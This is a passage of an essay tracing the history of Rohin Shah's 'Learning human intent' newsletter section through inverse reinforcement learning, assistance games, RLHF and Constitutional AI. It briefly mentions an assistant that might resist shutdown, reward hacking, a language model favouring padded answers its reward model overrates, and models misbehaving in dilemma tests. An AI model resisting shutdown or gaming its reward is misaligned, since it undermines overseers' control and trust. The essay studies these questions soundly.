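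By December 2020, Shah no longer accepted his original reason for doing this work. He told Daniel Filan, in a podcast interview about the paper, that he had once expected a superintelligent system to look like an expected utility maximiser. The important thing would then be to give it the right utility function, and inverse reinforcement learning seemed a natural way to find one. He said he "would not bet" on the paper mattering for the alignment of very capable AI. He still thought a helpful AI would need to infer people's preferences, but from many sources. If someone asked it to design a city, it might read books on planning, survey the future residents and check its plans with the person who asked. Filan suggested that watching people do the task might be a fifth of this, but Shah said he was imagining much less.

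### Narrower goals and assistance

One way to reduce the problem is to learn rewards for particular tasks, which doesn't require finding a "true human utility function". *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposes this, and Shah classed the proposal as a form of narrow value learning in issue 34 of the Alignment Newsletter. A mistake about how people choose can still cause the system to learn the wrong rewards, but the user can at least judge the results, often even when she couldn't have done the work herself.

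In recursive reward modelling, a person evaluating a harder task would have AI assistants. To judge a fantasy novel, for instance, she might use one system to summarise the plot and another to assess the prose. Shah was unsure how this would work for something like teaching maths to children, where it takes days or months to get a result that anyone could evaluate.

He also questioned whether to use reward functions at all. Five months after praising the separation of "what to do" from "how to do it", he said it was an open question whether this separation was desirable, and noted that the rewards deep learning methods infer often don't generalise. He found reward functions unintuitive for people to work with. He suspected that if an AI could understand instructions in ordinary language, he wouldn't want it to translate them into a reward function first.

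Assistance games keep the reward function but leave the AI uncertain about it. An AI that doesn't know what its user wants has a reason to ask her. If she tries to switch it off, it can infer that it was probably doing something bad. Shah said in his talk that it would therefore allow the shutdown. AN #42 makes the more cautious claim that the AI might still resist but would at least stop what it was doing. Assistance games also take a great deal of computation. They need an accurate model of how a person's preferences relate to her behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to them too.

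Shah still liked them. He told Filan that they were a "nice crisp formalisation" of helpfulness, although some of their simplifying assumptions were false. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), which Shah co-wrote and TalkRL featured in its podcast interview with him, argues for combining learning the reward and acting on it in a single policy. In the garden, such a robot could carry the tools along the stretch that both routes share and ask about the flowers only when it reached the fork. A system that had to finish learning the reward before acting couldn't plan this way. The paper treats the model that had seemed to unite the methods in AN #42 as an alternative to one of them.

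### Are preferences the right thing to learn?

Both replies still depend on there being something fairly definite for the system to learn. Shah noted in his review that assistance games depend on a true utility function that the human knows. He added that this "is not the case", though researchers were working on it. He had given Perry an example of how values can fail to cover new circumstances. Someone may sincerely believe that every person's vote should count equally. If people could copy themselves as software, one person could make millions of copies and win every election. The belief, taken literally, would support this outcome, but the person who holds it has probably never thought about it. Shah said that inverse reinforcement learning starts from a "fundamentally flawed paradigm" when it aims at a timeless set of values. He preferred to build AI that does what people want now and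 changes along with them.

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues took the criticism further in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that preferences leave out much of what people's values mean, and that people may have values they can't put on a single scale. In their view, an AI should instead follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant, and the people it affects should negotiate those standards.

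Shah offered one answer to this in the comments on *What is ambitious value learning?*, where he argued that a suitable utility function exists as long as one can rank every possible course of action, because one can always construct a function that the best course maximises. Another commenter replied, rightly it seems, that this just moves the difficulty to defining "best". Shah had also considered having AI learn norms instead of values, in a post that AN #42 summarised. He thought this might be easier, since people learn norms well, but he worried that powerful AI would change the world quickly and that a system built to follow existing norms might not be able to adapt them.

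The objection is probably strongest against ambitious value learning, which needs one function to represent everything a person cares about. A robot that learns to keep off the flower bed needs much less, although its owner may still have to correct it if she changes her mind.

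## What happened to the label and to the work?

Shah last used "Learning human intent" in AN #169, whose audio version came out on 24 November 2021. None of the four later issues has the section. The full show notes in MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast Alignment Newsletter Podcast* suggest that he had nothing to file under the heading, rather than that he had dropped it.

| Issue | Audio version | Headings under "Technical AI alignment" | Entries |
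|---|---|---|---|
| AN #168 | 28 October 2021 | None | 0 |
| AN #169 | 24 November 2021 | Learning human intent; Forecasting; Miscellaneous | 4 |
| AN #170 | 8 December 2021 | Problems | 1 |
| AN #171 | 23 January 2022 | Field building | 1 |
| AN #172 | 5 July 2022 | None | 0 |
| AN #173 | 21 July 2022 | Problems; Field building | 2 |

The four entries after AN #169 are a paper on reward hacking (in which a system exploits errors in its reward function), a paper on the risks of language models, a course curriculum and a career guide. None of them belongs under the missing heading. The heading was also missing from AN #168 and returned in the next issue.

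One other paper in AN #173 might count against this reading. It describes simulated agents that must visit coloured spheres in an order they don't know, and that learn to follow an expert who knows it. The agents trained only with bots, but could then learn from a human player. Shah filed the paper under reinforcement learning, in the part of the issue for general progress in AI. He could have filed it under "Learning human intent", as he did with some imitation papers in 2018. But the agent follows the expert to learn what earns a reward, not what the expert wants. The heading most likely ended when the newsletter did.

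### The last papers under the heading

The "Learning human intent" section of AN #166, from October 2021, includes B-Pref, a preference-learning paper by Kimin Lee and colleagues. B-Pref tests systems that learn from a teacher's choices between pairs of behaviours. The teachers are simulated, and the researchers could make them short-sighted or careless. Existing methods worked well when the teacher was consistent, but were not robust to mistakes.

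Both papers in AN #169 are about inverse reinforcement learning from people who choose badly. Daniel Jarrett, Alihan Hüyük and colleagues proposed a framework that separates a person's beliefs, decision-making and rewards, so that researchers can fix some of these and learn the rest. Using medical data, they specified a reward function for what the doctors were supposed to want, then inferred how the doctors must have been thinking. Relative to that reward function, the doctors seemed significantly less optimistic when diagnosing dementia in women and elderly patients.

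The other paper, *Human irrationality* by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, found that a system can do very badly if it assumes people are noisily rational when their mistakes are systematic. This surprised Shah, whose own experiments had suggested that the assumption would do little harm. He thought the results might differ partly because the two papers measured different things. Suppose the garden owner's true scores are 0 for route A and 1 for route B, and a system infers 0.9 and 1. It is badly wrong about A but still takes B. Chan and colleagues' measure penalised this kind of error, while Shah's counted only the reward the system went on to earn.

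Inverse reinforcement learning was going out of fashion by then. In AN #167, a month earlier, Dan Hendrycks summarised a list of open problems in machine learning safety that he had written with three colleagues. He remarked that some once very popular approaches were now neglected, "such as inverse reinforcement learning", possibly because progress was hard. He also said it had taken him about a year to reorient himself after GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

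### Fewer papers, then no newsletter

Shah's own interests had changed too. In AN #149 (May 2021), he explained that only a few subfields had seemed particularly relevant when he started, "especially reward learning", and that he had tried to cover most of the good work in them. As he learned more, he became excited about more subfields than he could keep up with. He then relied much more on quick judgements about which papers would be interesting, and left out many good ones.

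His retrospective on the newsletter's first three years, from the previous month, gives a second reason. He was summarising fewer articles per issue, even though there was more alignment research than before. His summaries had become longer, because he now tried to explain a paper's main ideas well enough that readers wouldn't need the original. He had also become more opinionated, and chose articles partly by how well they fitted his understanding of alignment. He warned readers not to treat his selection as an evaluation of anyone's work.

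In both pieces, Shah used learning from human feedback as his example of research that could be very important but that he might not feature. In AN #149, the example was a paper with all the practical tricks for making learning from human feedback work, which probably wouldn't be a highlight because many alignment researchers don't train systems that way.

Shah summarised two papers in the section in AN #169, the same number as in AN #8. The earlier issue had five more entries, but these were only titles, which he later stopped including because hardly anyone seemed to click on the links. He also continued to work on the subject himself. AN #149 includes a paper he wrote with David Lindner and others, which extended his earlier idea of learning from the state in which people have left a place. Given a single snapshot of a simulated robot balancing on one leg, their system learned to balance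 in a somewhat similar way.

The newsletter stopped for more ordinary reasons. In AN #172, Shah apologised for the gap of more than five months since AN #171, saying that he had been very busy and "also a bit tired of writing it". He intended to start again but couldn't promise an issue every week. AN #173 came out about two weeks later, and Shah's index lists nothing after it. He doesn't seem to have announced that the newsletter had ended.

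### What other people called it

Nobody else seems to have adopted "Learning human intent" as the name of a category, though similar phrases appear elsewhere. In a university lecture on robot learning, a slide introducing inverse reinforcement learning is titled "Human Intent Inference". The abstract of a Fields Institute talk, *Aligning ML Systems with Human Intent*, defines a system as "intent aligned" if its behaviour matches its designer's goals, many of which are implicit. In that talk, matching human intent is the aim of alignment as a whole.

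Shah used another name while the heading was still in use. In an interview with TalkRL, he called the general class of methods "learning from human feedback", and he included both demonstrations and comparisons in it. The highlight of AN #155, in July 2021, was BASALT, which he and his colleagues described as a benchmark for learning from human feedback. Its Minecraft tasks, such as building a waterfall and taking a picture of it, have no reward function. People judge the results by comparing videos.

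"Feedback" was becoming the usual word elsewhere. In October 2021, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy asked for proposals on four topics, including "techniques for enhancing human feedback". As Shah summarised it in AN #168, the problem was how people can train a model that knows more than they do. Researchers might train a model to translate into a language that the people giving feedback can't read. Open Philanthropy hoped to test methods including recursive reward modelling. *AI Alignment*, a long survey that Jiaming Ji and colleagues first published in 2023, has "learning from feedback" as one of its main divisions. That division covers imitation learning, inverse reinforcement learning and preference modelling, and is probably the closest later match to Shah's section.

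Others kept the older vocabulary of values and preferences. In *2023 Alignment Research Updates* (2023), the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI reported on more efficient algorithms for value learning under "value alignment", alongside its work on robustness and model evaluation. The *‘preference learning’ directory* on Gwern Branwen's website lists papers on language models and image generators, as well as theoretical work on comparing reward functions. Some of its entries, such as *RLAIF* (2023), are about feedback from AI systems, which "Learning human intent" would not describe well.

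Shah was later the first author of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans for AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. The paper divides the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It proposes two defences against misalignment. The first is to train the model well, and the second is to limit the harm it could do if training fails, for example by monitoring it. Most research on human feedback falls under the first, in particular under "amplified oversight", which means using AI to help people judge an AI's work. None of the paper's main categories is for inferring rewards from behaviour.

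In this scheme, "intent" means the developer's intent, and an AI is misaligned when it does something it knows its developer didn't intend. An assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges has made a mistake, which is a separate category. Much of the work under the old heading was meant to prevent such mistakes by giving systems a better idea of what people want. By 2025, Shah and his colleagues were more concerned about systems that understand this well but do something else.

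### From reward modelling to chatbots

The most influential use of these methods came during the newsletter's long gap. In early 2022, OpenAI presented InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to follow instructions. In their paper, Long Ouyang and colleagues describe their aim as aligning language models with "user intent". Neither of the newsletter's two remaining issues covers the paper.

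InstructGPT combined several methods that Shah had filed together. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to a range of requests, and the model learned to imitate those answers. Then the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

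The reward model used the choice formula from the garden example, with pairs of answers in place of routes. Training adjusted the scores so that the formula's probabilities fit people's choices as closely as possible.

In the last step, the language model doesn't receive the full score. To stop it from drifting too far towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate, researchers subtract a penalty:

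*r* − *λ* · ln(*π* / *π*₀)

where *π* is the probability that the model now gives to an answer, *π*₀ is the probability it gave before this step, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that *λ* is 0.2, and that a concise answer scores 2 and is as likely as it was before. A padded answer scores 2.5 because the reward model has a weakness for length. Once training has made the padded answer 20 times as likely as it was, its penalty is 0.2 × ln 20 ≈ 0.6. This leaves it with 1.9, which is less than the concise answer gets, so training stops favouring it. The penalty limits the damage from a bad reward model, but doesn't correct it.

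People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues said they had aligned the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not with human values in general. In Shah's terms, this was narrow value learning, though applied to a very wide range of requests.

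OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way later that year, and RLHF became a standard part of building a chatbot. Direct preference optimisation, introduced in 2023, simplified the method by training the language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. Alignment research was only one of the sources of RLHF. RLHF Book says that "many fields converged" into it, and traces the idea of scoring choices back to a logic textbook of 1662.

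### Inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games

Inverse reinforcement learning didn't disappear, but it lost the central place it had in Shah's early issues. Part of it survives under the name of reward modeling. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, a 2025 review by Hao Sun and Mihaela van der Schaar, treats building a reward model from human data as a form of inverse reinforcement learning. This makes sense because both infer a reward from what people choose, though the people whose choices train a reward model are usually contractors comparing answers, not people going about their own business.

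Assistance games have had a modest revival. Their main practical problem was the computation they required, which had limited researchers to very simple examples. *AssistanceZero* (2025), by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, applied them to building houses in Minecraft, where the assistant doesn't know which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures its partner has in mind. One network predicts both the partner's next actions and the reward, and the assistant uses these predictions to plan, much as AlphaZero plans its moves in chess. The assistant did better than those trained by imitation or ordinary reinforcement learning, and people working with it needed significantly fewer actions to finish a building.

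The Minecraft result is good evidence that researchers can apply assistance games to problems much larger than a small grid. It is weaker evidence that assistance games could replace RLHF, as Laidlaw and colleagues hope. A Minecraft house has a definite final shape and people place blocks in fairly predictable ways, whereas someone asking a chatbot for advice may not have a particular answer in mind.

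### Telling the model what people want

A more recent approach is to write down what people want. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave a language model a list of principles and had it criticise and revise its own answers. The model then compared pairs of answers using the principles, and these comparisons replaced human judgements about which answers were harmful. Shah had suspected that a system able to understand ordinary language wouldn't need people's instructions translated into a reward function. This method still has a reward model, but people write the specification in English.

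In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues tested how well such training carries over to new situations, using older versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself. It also helped to train on stories of AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

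The last result resembles the problem with the imitator in the garden, which had learned what its owner did but not why. Explaining the reasons seems to help, at least in these experiments, but it hasn't solved the problem. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.
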